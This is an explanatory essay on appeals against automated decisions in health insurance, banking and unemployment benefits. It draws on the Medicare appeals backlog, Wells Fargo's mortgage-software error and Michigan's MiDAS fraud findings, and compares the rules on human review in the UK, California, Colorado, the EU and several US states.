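HHS first reduced the backlog by settling cases in bulk. It offered to pay hospitals 68 percent of the disputed amount, which had resolved about 258,000 appeals by the end of fiscal 2015. This was much faster than holding hearings, but nobody decided which refusals were wrong, so a hospital that settled got 68 percent whether it deserved full payment or nothing.

At the end of fiscal 2018, 417,198 Medicare appeals were pending, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare appeals backlog down more than 52% since 2015, HHS reports*. In November 2018, federal judge James Boasberg ordered HHS to cut the backlog by 19 percent in fiscal 2019, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2021, and to eliminate it in 2022 (American Hospital Association, 2018).

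Congress paid for 170 teams, each led by a judge, according to the American Hospital Association (2022). Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog* reports that the extra funding doubled the office's capacity. HHS missed the final deadline, with 19,802 overdue appeals left in September 2022, and the court gave it more time.

As of March 31, 2023, only 663 appeals had been open for more than 90 days, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Status Report* (2023), filed with HHS. Half of all pending appeals were no more than 36 days old. The hospitals objected that 58 of the 663 were "big box" appeals, which can each contain hundreds or thousands of claims, so more work might remain than the number of appeals suggested.

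The backlog shrank partly because the office had more judges and partly because it received fewer appeals. In the first half of fiscal 2023 it received 20,885, a rate of about 42,000 a year and less than a tenth of the 2014 peak. One team decides roughly 1,000 cases a year, so 170 teams could handle about 170,000, and at the 2014 rate the backlog would have kept growing. Fewer audits contributed a great deal to the decline in appeals. Recovery auditors' findings led to 97 new appeals in one quarter of 2019, according to the American Hospital Association.

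The average processing time kept rising for five years after the backlog peaked, reaching 1,430 days in fiscal 2020. The average covers cases the office closes during the year, so closing old ones raises it. An appeals office should also track the age of its open cases, which shows much earlier whether the queue is growing or shrinking.

#### Waits now

Hearing cases have taken about 70 days on average in fiscal 2026, within the legal limit, and the HHS hearings office usually records new appeals within about a week. HHS says the office screens new requests to find appeals filed by patients themselves, handles those first, and decides urgent disputes over prescription drugs within ten days.

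Some of the delay has moved up a level, to the Medicare Appeals Council. About 11,000 appeals were waiting there in 2025, down from 31,000 in 2017, according to the law firm Polsinelli. HHS had just dismissed at least 15 attorneys hired to reduce that number, and the firm expected about 2,000 fewer decisions that year as a result. In ICD10monitor's *Medicare Appeals Backlog Shifts to Medicare Appeals Council*, a lawyer for health care providers writes that many now wait six months, nine months or longer for a decision due in 90 days.

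When the Council misses its deadline, a provider can take the case to federal court. The lawyer considers this an advantage because the judge is independent of Medicare. It's a much smaller advantage for a patient who can't afford a lawyer or whose claim is below the court's minimum dollar amount.

### How a queue grows

Suppose an insurer's software makes one million decisions a day and 1 percent of them are wrong. If people appeal 10 percent of the 10,000 wrong decisions, and nobody appeals a correct one, the insurer receives 1,000 appeals a day. If its reviewers can handle 800, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After a year it contains

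200 × 365 = 73,000 appeals

Reviewers who take cases in order need 73,000 ÷ 800, or about 91 days, to reach an appeal that arrives on the last day of that year. In general, if *A* appeals arrive each day, reviewers can handle *C* of them, and A is larger than C, the wait after *t* days is

(A − C)t / C

With these numbers, the wait grows by one day every four days. A reviewer may see little difference between one week and the next, so the insurer can fall months behind before anyone considers the delay an emergency.

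Hiring enough reviewers to handle 1,000 appeals a day stops the backlog from growing but doesn't reduce the 73,000 old cases, and every new appeal waits 73 days as long as that backlog remains. Clearing it in a year requires handling 1,200 appeals a day, 50 percent more than at the start. The insurer could instead reduce the software's error rate from 1 to 0.8 percent. Appeals would fall to 800 a day, and the backlog would stop growing without any new reviewers.

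Taking urgent cases first protects the people who would be harmed most by waiting, but it adds no capacity. If 100 of the 1,000 daily appeals are urgent and reviewers decide them the same day, they have time for only 700 of the other 900. After a year, a new non-urgent appeal waits about 104 days instead of 91.

The other 9,000 wrong decisions a day never enter the queue.

### Who carries the risk in the meantime

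An institution can reduce the harm of waiting by letting the person keep the money or service until it decides the dispute. This *interim protection* has three common forms.

Under *provisional credit*, the bank returns the disputed money while it investigates. If the customer turns out to be wrong, the bank can take the money back, but it bears the risk that the customer has spent it.

*Continued benefits* work the same way for services. A person on Medicaid who appeals before a cut takes effect can usually keep the existing benefit until the hearing decision. The state may recover the cost if she loses, so someone unsure of her case may not ask to keep the benefit. A Medicare patient who contests a hospital discharge in time can stay until noon on the day after the reviewer decides and pay no more than the usual charges.

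With *paused collection*, the institution waits before collecting money it says someone owes. Medicare does this for providers, but only through the second level of appeal. During the backlog, it could therefore collect from a clinic years before a judge heard the clinic's appeal. Medicare owes interest if the clinic wins, but the clinic may have closed by then.

Interim protection mostly helps people who already have the coverage or credit in dispute. A patient waiting for a first stay in a nursing facility and a borrower who was refused a loan both get nothing in the meantime.

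To decide whether to offer it, a designer can compare two expected losses. Let *w* be the chance that the appeal succeeds, *H* the harm of waiting without protection, *M* the money paid in the meantime, and *u* the share of M that the institution could not get back if the appeal failed. Protection is worthwhile when

wH > (1 − w)uM

Suppose a state wants to stop a patient's home care, which would cost $3,600 over a three-month appeal. She has a 40 percent chance of winning, and losing the care would do $10,000 of harm. If she lost the appeal, the state could recover only a tenth of the money. The expected harm from wrongly stopping the care is $4,000 (40 percent of $10,000). The expected unrecovered cost of continuing it is $1,944 (60 percent of $3,240), so the care should continue.

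Provisional credit also gives a bank a reason to investigate quickly, a benefit the formula leaves out. A bank that takes longer than ten business days has its own money at risk, and it is the party that can speed up the investigation. Without such protection, a slow review costs the institution nothing and may even save it money.

Institutions sometimes protect themselves at the customer's expense. From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it suspected a fraudulent deposit, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). The bank relied largely on an automated system that selected accounts for employees to review, so a person could be involved before the freeze. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

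The bank agreed to provide over $160 million to more than a million customers, or roughly $160 each. It did not admit or deny the findings. The CFPB also required the bank to use a narrower restraint, such as holding only the suspect deposit, when that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. A customer with a doubtful $500 check could still use the rest of her balance to pay the rent.

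### How long a shared fault goes unnoticed

Suppose an update to the insurer's software introduces a fault that makes one decision in 1,000 wrong. Auditors examine 50 random decisions a day, so on average they take 20 days to find an affected one. By then the software has made 20 million decisions, 20,000 of them wrong because of the fault.

A rarer fault does as much damage before the auditors first see it. If it affected one decision in 10,000, finding it would take 200 days on average, and the number of wrong decisions would again be about 20,000. With *N* decisions and *a* audited cases a day, and a fault that strikes a share *f* of decisions, the average time to the first sighting is 1/(af) days. The number of wrong decisions by then is

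Nf × 1/(af) = N/a

The expected damage does not depend on how often the fault occurs. To halve that damage, an insurer has to audit twice as many cases or find a faster way to detect faults.

The time to detect a fault can also differ widely from the average by chance. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, the auditors have an even chance of seeing it within 14 days but a 5 percent chance of missing it for 60 days, by which time some 60,000 decisions would be wrong.

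The auditors may not recognize the first case as part of a pattern. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong for other reasons, they'll find about ten ordinary errors in the same 20 days. They may need three similar cases before they suspect a common cause, and finding three takes 60 days on average.

Appeals can expose the fault sooner if it causes refusals. About 100 of the 1,000 people wrongly refused each day would appeal. The insurer can notice this only if it sorts appeals by the reason for the refusal, because a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 appeals a day could be mistaken for a busy month. The extra appeals also make the backlog grow by 300 a day instead of 200.

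The insurer could detect some faults before anyone appeals by counting each day's refusals by ground. If its software normally refuses 500 requests a day for "no valid authorization" and a fault adds 1,000, the count would triple on the first day. The count would not reveal a fault that had been there from the start, or one that affected only a few people a week.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage calculation

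Wells Fargo's software had a fault of that second kind. The federal Home Affordable Modification Program, which began in 2009, helped struggling homeowners by having lenders reduce their mortgage payments. Wells Fargo used software to calculate who qualified, and the calculation included foreclosure lawyers' fees.

The program capped those fees. Gibbs Law Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2020) explains that the tool added the cap to the actual fees instead of using it as an upper limit. Hypothetically, if a borrower's fees were $1,500 and the cap was $2,000, the tool would have counted $3,500. The higher total made some qualified borrowers look unqualified.

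The error lasted from March 15, 2010 to April 30, 2018, according to a disclosure by the bank reported in Fortune (2018). In that time the bank refused a modification or repayment plan to 870 customers who should have qualified, and foreclosed on about 545 of them. Some might have lost their homes anyway, since a modification doesn't help a borrower who can't afford the reduced payment.

The fault affected 870 cases in eight years, or about two borrowers a week, so a small random audit would probably have missed it. Borrowers could not easily have found it either, because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the bank has counted the legal fees correctly.

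The CFPB says Wells Fargo learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it had not affected anyone's chance of a loan modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation, and the plaintiffs date a partial fix to 2015. In March 2018 the bank discovered that the fault was still there. It had taken more than three years to first detect the problem, and more than four further years passed because it had misjudged what it found.

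The bank could have tested its conclusion in 2013 by recalculating every past refusal with the correct fees. A single borrower who qualified under the corrected calculation would have shown that the fault mattered.

#### Repayment

Wells Fargo found more affected people as it looked further. In August 2018 it disclosed 625 wrong refusals and 400 foreclosures and set aside $8 million, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Compliance Failures Result in Hundreds of Accidental Foreclosures*. Three months later it raised the number of refusals to 870.

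The bank sent these borrowers letters of apology and paid some of them, mostly between $5,000 and $15,000. The letters also invited them to settle disputes through mediation. After borrowers sued in December 2018, the court ordered the bank to write again and tell people about the lawsuit and their right to a lawyer.

In October 2020 Judge William Alsup approved an $18.5 million settlement for 512 borrowers who had lost their homes, according to Gibbs Mura's *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*. Each borrower was to receive between $14,000 and $120,000. Orrick (2021) describes a further $21.8 million for more people who had lost homes. Final approval in January 2022 brought the total to $40.3 million, according to Shaak's *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers*.

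By December 2022 the CFPB was reporting about $77.2 million in compensation for roughly 3,200 mortgage accounts. This count covers a broader range of wrong results than the earlier ones, so not all of the increase comes from newly discovered refusals. The payments averaged about $24,000 an account and did not return anyone's house. Someone the bank wrongly refused in 2011 could have waited seven years for an apology and longer for most of the money.

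The CFPB found that the bank made another such error from July 2013 to September 2018, when it mistakenly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and so never considered them for a modification. The bank also paid $12 million to settle a separate case over modification errors in 2018 and 2019, according to Keller Rohrback's *Wells Fargo Mortgage Modification "Glitch" Litigation*.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

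Wells Fargo's software wrongly turned people down for help, whereas software that Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013 accused people of fraud and started the process of collecting money from them. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared what workers and employers had reported, and in many cases it found fraud without any human involvement.

One source of error was how MiDAS handled wages. Employers report pay by the quarter, and the system could spread that pay evenly across all 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the system would calculate that she had earned $500 in every week, including the weeks she was unemployed. Her honest report of no earnings for those weeks would then appear false.

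Michigan's MiDAS system sent suspects a questionnaire and gave them ten days to answer, often through an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not reply, the system could find them guilty of fraud. They then owed the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of taking $3,000 owed $15,000 before interest. The state collected by taking people's tax refunds and part of their wages. Many first learned of the accusation when the state took this money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

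Lawyers who represented these workers noticed that their cases had much in common. In April 2015, workers and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. That August, the agency stopped letting the system make fraud decisions by itself, 22 months after it had begun doing so.

The agency then reviewed the old cases and finished in August 2017:

| How the agency had decided | Cases | Wrong fraud findings |
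|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these rates imply about 44,000 wrong accusations. Staff had a lower error rate than the software alone, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Their 44 percent error rate still reflects poorly on the human part of the process.

The agency refunded about $21 million. A worker whom MiDAS accused in its first weeks could have waited almost four years for a refund, which did not undo any bankruptcy or eviction during the wait. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that workers could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. That October, nine years after switching the system on, the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

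The agency reached people who never saw the notice because it reopened every fraud finding from the period, whether or not anyone had complained. If it had corrected only the cases that people appealed on time, it would have missed most of these people.

### Repairing every affected case

A *look-back* is a review of all past decisions that a fault might have affected. In the insurer's example, the fault caused 20,000 wrong decisions before anyone noticed it. If the insurer corrected only the 10 percent that people appealed, 18,000 would remain wrong.

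The insurer should first stop the damage. It can switch back to the earlier version of the software, or have a person review every decision of the affected kind before it takes effect, until the correction works. If the fault causes people to lose money or benefits, the insurer should also pause collection, even for those who haven't appealed.

The insurer then has to establish when the fault began. The date of the first complaint is usually too late, and the date of the software update that caused the fault is better. The insurer can trace the fault to an update only if it has recorded which software version made each decision and what information that version used, so the designer has to provide for reviews of past decisions before the system starts making them.

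With those records, the insurer can run all 20 million decisions through the corrected software and list those that change. It should include partial approvals and withdrawn applications, since someone may have given up after being wrongly asked for documents. It should also check whether the recorded information was right. Recalculating would have been enough to correct the error in Wells Fargo's legal fees, but in Michigan someone sometimes had to find out which weeks a person had worked.

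The insurer can test its search against known cases. Suppose 2,000 people have appealed successfully because of the fault, and the search, run without using those appeals, finds 1,900 of them. It missed 5 percent of the known cases, so it probably missed about 5 percent of the others, or around 900 people. The true number is higher if people with unusual files are both harder to find and less likely to appeal. Someone who did not build the software should therefore examine the 100 missed cases for what they have in common.

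After that, the insurer should pay people without waiting for them to ask. If it sent claim forms to 20,000 people and 30 percent returned them, 14,000 would get nothing. The main payments in the first Wells Fargo settlement required no claim form. Borrowers had to apply only if they wanted compensation for severe emotional distress, which the bank's records could not show.

Correcting an error also requires undoing the consequences of the original decision. Paying a medical bill that was initially refused does not remove the debt from the patient's credit report or refund the interest on the card she used to pay it. A worker may need the state to cancel a penalty as well as restore the benefit. The institution also needs the legal power to reopen old decisions, which Georgia apparently lacked in many cases.

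Some of the people affected will have moved or died, so the institution should search for current addresses and pay estates where it can, rather than close a case after sending one letter to an old address. It also needs a simple way for people to report that they were left out. If many of them are right, the search for affected people was too narrow, and the institution should run it again for everyone.

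## What regulators accept, and why some doubt later checks

An institution that finds a fault affecting many decisions should correct all of them, whether or not anyone complained. Laws on automated decisions seldom require this. They mostly give individuals the right to have a person review their own case if they ask.

The UK, California and Colorado let software decide first, as long as people can challenge the result. The European Union bans many purely automated decisions unless an exception applies. A growing number of US states require a clinician to decide before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds.

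### The UK's right to challenge a decision

Until February 5, 2026, UK law barred institutions from making significant decisions about people by software alone, with a few exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's data protection law. The government calls this a "more permissive framework", according to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

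They cover decisions that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone and are made with "no meaningful human involvement". The institution must have safeguards that do four things for that person, whom the law calls the data subject:

- "provide the data subject with information about decisions"
- "enable the data subject to make representations"
- "enable the data subject to obtain human intervention"
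- "enable the data subject to contest such decisions"

None of these duties requires prior human review. A lender can refuse an application in seconds as long as it explains the decision and lets the applicant have a person review it.

Banks and insurers have no general exemption, and the rules are stricter when software uses health data or other sensitive information. An insurer may then leave a decision to software only if the customer explicitly consents, or if using the data serves a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. UK law recognizes some insurance purposes as serving such an interest, so an insurer may qualify, but it must show this before automating the decision.

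The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, published draft guidance in March 2026. The consultation closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026), but the guidance is still a draft. A statutory code of practice on the subject was also still to come in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says, for example, that freezing an account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision when a bank's software does it. In another example, a bank's software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a human reviews the decision only if the customer objects. The ICO considers that decision solely automated.

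Not every automatic result counts as a decision, though. If a business accepts only certain payment cards, software that rejects the others only applies a rule a person has set. By the same reasoning, an insurer's automatic rejection of a duplicate bill might fall outside the articles. But fixed rules can contain errors, as Wells Fargo's fee calculation did, and people harmed by them might have no right to human intervention under this reading.

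The second part of the draft, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), covers what happens after a decision. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the software identified. A general privacy notice is not enough. The institution must answer a challenge within one month, or three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

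The change may affect fewer institutions than the wording suggests. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a Bank of England survey in which 75 percent of UK financial firms used AI in 2024. Of their AI applications, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Most firms therefore keep a person somewhere in the process, and whether they owe customers these safeguards depends on what that person does.

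### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California explicitly lets businesses choose between allowing people to avoid the software and allowing them to appeal its decisions. The state approved the rules in September 2025, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), the state's privacy regulator. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions by January 1, 2027.

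Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business that lets software make a "significant decision" without human involvement must usually let people opt out. Significant decisions include granting or refusing a loan, a bank account or health care. The business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to "a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision".

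That reviewer must understand the software's output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and consider whatever the person submits. The appeal process must be easy to use and require "minimal steps". The business has 45 days to respond and can extend this to 90.

The two options mean different amounts of work for a lender. Suppose it receives 100,000 applications and refuses 40,000. If 5 percent of applicants opt out, its staff must decide 5,000 applications without the software. If it offers appeals instead and 5 percent of refused applicants use them, staff review 2,000 decisions and leave the other 98,000 unreviewed.

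The rules cover few of the decisions that banks and insurers make. The CPPA dropped "insurance" from its definition of a significant decision to simplify compliance for businesses, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Information that a customer submits with an insurance claim falls under the state's insurance code instead.

The underlying privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, so the rules do not cover most of the data banks hold on personal loans. They could still cover a self-employed baker's business loan, because the federal law protects only people who borrow for personal or household purposes. The statute also exempts most patient data protected by federal health privacy law.

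The CPPA narrowed the rules in other ways after public comments. An early draft covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the final version covers only software that decides without human involvement. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had objected that the draft conflicted with existing rights and exemptions. The agency says it may return to both definitions.

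### Colorado's notice, correction and review

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI. It would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems' effects. The state repealed the law on May 14, 2026, before enforcing it. The narrower law that replaced it removes the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

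The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the result goes against someone, the company must explain the decision and the software's role within 30 days. The person can then have errors in their data corrected and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

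The law does not define "commercially reasonable", though the state's attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by January 1. The phrase could exclude the people who most need a review. A $500 loan earns a lender little, so paying someone to reconsider a refusal may not be commercially reasonable. But the refusal could cost an applicant far more than $500 if she needs the loan to repair the car she drives to work.

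Colorado's law is broader than California's and the UK's in one respect. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes it. The law therefore still covers a decision when an employee approves the software's recommendation.

Its exemptions are also broad:

- **Insurers** that are subject to a separate Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms comply automatically in their insurance business. That law doesn't give a refused customer the new act's right to human review.
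- **Health insurers** are also largely exempt if they fall under federal health privacy law.
- **Banks** lose an earlier exemption. The 2024 act exempted some federally regulated companies on certain conditions, and Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* notes that the new one does not. Lenders can, however, combine its notices with those that federal credit law already requires.
- **Fraud prevention** falls outside the definition of a covered decision. A customer whose bank automatically freezes her account over a suspicious check may therefore have no right to review under this law.

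Companies must keep records, which may include the version of the software they used, for at least three years. These records make it possible to search for other people harmed by the same fault, but three years can be too short for errors like Wells Fargo's mortgage error, which lasted eight years.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. The AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and a court order pausing enforcement also covers the law that replaced it. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the new law to take effect on schedule unless xAI won a further order.

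### Who counts as a reviewer

All three jurisdictions try to exclude the reviewer who simply signs whatever the software produces.

| | UK draft guidance | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can alter the decision | Can make or change the decision | Can approve, modify or override the decision |
| Evidence | Considers the data and factors behind the decision | Analyzes the output and other relevant information | Considers the relevant primary evidence available |
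| Knowledge | Understands the system's logic, limits and risks | Can interpret and use the output | Has training and knows the system's purpose, limits and main factors |
| Effect of human involvement before the decision | The rules on automated decisions do not apply | The rules on automated decisions do not apply | The rules still apply if the software materially influenced the result |

ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna refused claims in 1.2 seconds each without opening the patient's file. A doctor who does this would fail all three tests. The loan officers in China who spent half an hour with each applicant and made the final decision would probably pass, if they had enough training on the software.

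The ICO also requires that a person be able to change every decision before the institution applies it. Designing the software or entering the data does not meet this requirement. If a lender checks 500 of its 10,000 daily decisions, the other 9,500 are still solely automated.

The ICO uses *human involvement* for what amounts to prior review, and *human intervention* for a review that the affected person requests afterwards. A spot check satisfies neither requirement, because it leaves some decisions unreviewed and the affected person does not request it. An institution therefore can't replace appeals with random audits for UK customers, however good the audits are.

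None of these definitions includes *q*, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers stop. A reviewer can have the authority, training and documents that the law requires and still miss most errors. Court staff in Los Angeles, for example, had the files but missed the defects in the sample. An institution that meets the legal definition therefore still has to measure whether its review works.

### Article 22 in the European Union

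The EU restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this restriction to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behavior solely by automated processing.

European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, though the European Commission later tried to change that reading. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person gives explicit consent. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information.

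The EU also accepts appeals in place of prior review in some cases. A lender that relies on the exception for contracts or for consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Unlike a UK lender, an EU lender must first establish that an exception applies.

Necessity can be hard to prove. Under the authorities' guidelines, an automated decision isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. A lender with 50,000 applications a week has a better argument for using software alone than one with 50, which could ask an employee to read them.

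#### The SCHUFA ruling

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision after looking at a credit score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union limited that option in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

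The Court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit bureau then needs its own exception under Article 22, even if a bank employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. The ruling does not ban credit scores, and a score that plays only a small part in the lender's decision may fall outside Article 22.

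In February 2025 the Court also strengthened the right to an explanation, ruling that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company considers these a trade secret, it must submit them to a court or regulator. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

#### Consumer credit and the AI Act

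The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right. When a lender uses automated processing to help assess whether someone can repay, the borrower can demand an explanation, state her view and have the lender review both the assessment and its decision. The right applies even if a person also took part in the assessment. The lender must tell refused applicants about this right.

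The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes software as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, or if it assesses risk or sets prices in life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include private insurers' claims decisions, and it exempts software that detects financial fraud.

The EU's AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk software to assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee it. They must be able to override or stop the software and must watch for automation bias. The act does not generally require them to examine each decision before it takes effect. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

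### States that require a clinician to refuse care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further than any of these laws. Under it, an insurer's software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation.

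The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. Software can still approve a request alone, so an insurer must either pay a professional to examine a request for a cheap test or approve it automatically. The insurer can't avoid the expense of a professional by letting software refuse the request.

Other states word their rules differently. Nebraska does not let AI be the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds, which still allows a clinician to follow the AI's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment.

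These laws miss some important errors. In the federal study of Medicare Advantage refusals, one system refused a claim because it failed to recognize a valid authorization. Such a refusal involves no judgment of medical necessity, so a law about medical judgments might not require a clinician to review it.

Many patients also fall outside state law. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. It also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, but federal rules for that program require a physician or another suitable professional to review refusals on medical grounds before the insurer issues them. The WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare has a similar requirement.

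#### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried several times to limit state rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome.

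An executive order cannot repeal a state law. If Congress passes a law, its effect on SB 1120 will depend on the wording, because states have traditionally regulated insurance and Congress could let them keep that power. An insurer that designs its system around the weakest law now in force would have to rebuild it if the federal effort failed and more states followed California.

### What US bank regulators expect

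Federal credit law generally requires lenders to notify a refused applicant within 30 days and give the main reasons, or explain how to obtain them. It does not give the applicant a right to human review. Bank supervisors focus more on whether the lender's models work.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on *model risk*, which dated from 2011. Model risk is the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. In the new guidance, the agencies ask banks to test models, monitor their results and have people who did not build them challenge their assumptions. They expect more work on models that matter more, and the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets.

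The guidance isn't binding and doesn't call for reviews of individual loans, so it favors audits over prior review, at least as a way to keep the bank safe. Unlike most rules on automated decisions, it also covers wrong approvals, because a model that lends to too many people who cannot repay can threaten the bank.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The regulators consider these too new and fast-changing, and plan to ask for public comments. A bank might use a language model to read pay slips and a conventional model to calculate the risk of default. The guidance covers only the second, but if the first misreads an applicant's income, even a perfect risk model will produce the wrong result, so the bank should test the two together.

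### People who do not know their rights

Consumer advocates doubt that a right to appeal helps people much if they have never heard of it. The CPPA weakened its answer to this objection when it dropped a planned notice for people who receive an adverse decision. Californians learn about the appeal from a notice that the business must show them before it uses the software, and they may have forgotten that notice by the time they are refused.

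Colorado and the UK regulator, the ICO, take a better approach by having people told about their rights again once a decision has been made. Colorado requires that people receive an explanation of their rights within 30 days of an adverse decision. In its draft, the ICO asks institutions to explain these rights when they announce the decision.

But even a legally required notice can fail. Notices in Oregon were faulty, and online notices in Michigan went unread. An institution should therefore measure how many of the people it refused opened the notice and can explain what to do next, instead of counting how many notices it sent.

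### Rights that few people use

Only about one in nine Medicare Advantage refusals led to an appeal in 2024, and the HHS inspector general has raised concerns about refusals of nursing care that nobody appeals.

An insurer can reply that most people don't appeal because the refusal was right. The inspector general's 2022 study supports this for most prior authorization refusals, but that doesn't explain why insurers had not reversed most of the wrong ones three months later.

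Laws can make appeals depend less on the individual. In Medicare Advantage, the patient or provider must file the first appeal, but the later independent review is automatic. The UK, California and Colorado laws have no automatic independent review, and none requires the institution to audit a random sample of uncontested refusals.

### Harm that an appeal cannot undo

The California Medical Association, which sponsored SB 1120, represents doctors, who have a professional interest in keeping control of medical decisions and lose money when insurers refuse coverage. Their objection to later checks is still reasonable, because a patient whose cancer spreads while she waits for an appeal gains little from winning it.

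The general laws on automated decisions allow too much time for such cases. An institution can take one to three months to respond in the UK and 45 to 90 days in California. Colorado's act sets no deadline for the human review, though the attorney general's rules could add one. The ICO does ask institutions to consider how far people can reverse or reduce the effects of a decision within a certain time.

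Institutions that favor automation can reply that prior review delays people too. The ICO's assessment lists faster decisions and greater consistency among the benefits of automated systems. If a person had to examine every application, thousands of people with straightforward cases would wait so that a few could avoid an error.

SB 1120 avoids much of that conflict by letting software approve a scan at once and making only refusals wait for a clinician. An institution that decides to stop an existing benefit can also keep paying it while it hears the appeal. Neither solution fits every decision. A bank that waits for a person before freezing an account may lose the money to a thief within minutes.

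### Work that moves to the applicant

Two UK campaign groups, the Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch, opposed the change to UK law while it was before Parliament, arguing that it would weaken protection and leave people to defend themselves. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Consumer Reports criticized the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) for giving in to industry when it narrowed its rules.

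Replacing prior review with appeals can shift work from lenders to applicants. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, and a proper review takes an employee 20 minutes. Reviewing all 100 cases before refusing them takes about 33 hours. If the lender reviews only the cases that are appealed, and ten people appeal, its staff spend about three hours. But if each of the ten needs three hours to collect documents and write a letter, they spend 30 hours in total, about as much time as the lender saves, and the other 90 cases remain unreviewed.

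The UK government justifies the new rules by saying they let organizations use automation more widely. If that makes loans faster and cheaper, many borrowers will benefit without needing to appeal. Institutions can also take on some of the work of appealing by sending people the data behind a decision and filling in most of the appeal form for them. Lenders have their own reason to uphold the law's safeguards, since the ICO points out that unclear explanations lead to unnecessary challenges.

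The burden is heavier when the institution ignores a request. A UK customer can complain to the ICO, but critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) accuse the regulator of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and compare its new process to a "digital bin". In Colorado, people can't sue under the new act, so their right to review depends on whether the attorney general decides to act.

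### Reviewers who defer to the software

Lawmakers in the EU and Colorado addressed the risk that a reviewer will repeat the software's mistake. The AI Act mentions automation bias, and Colorado's definition of human review excludes anyone who "defaults" to the system's output. The ICO likewise says that human intervention "cannot be tokenistic".

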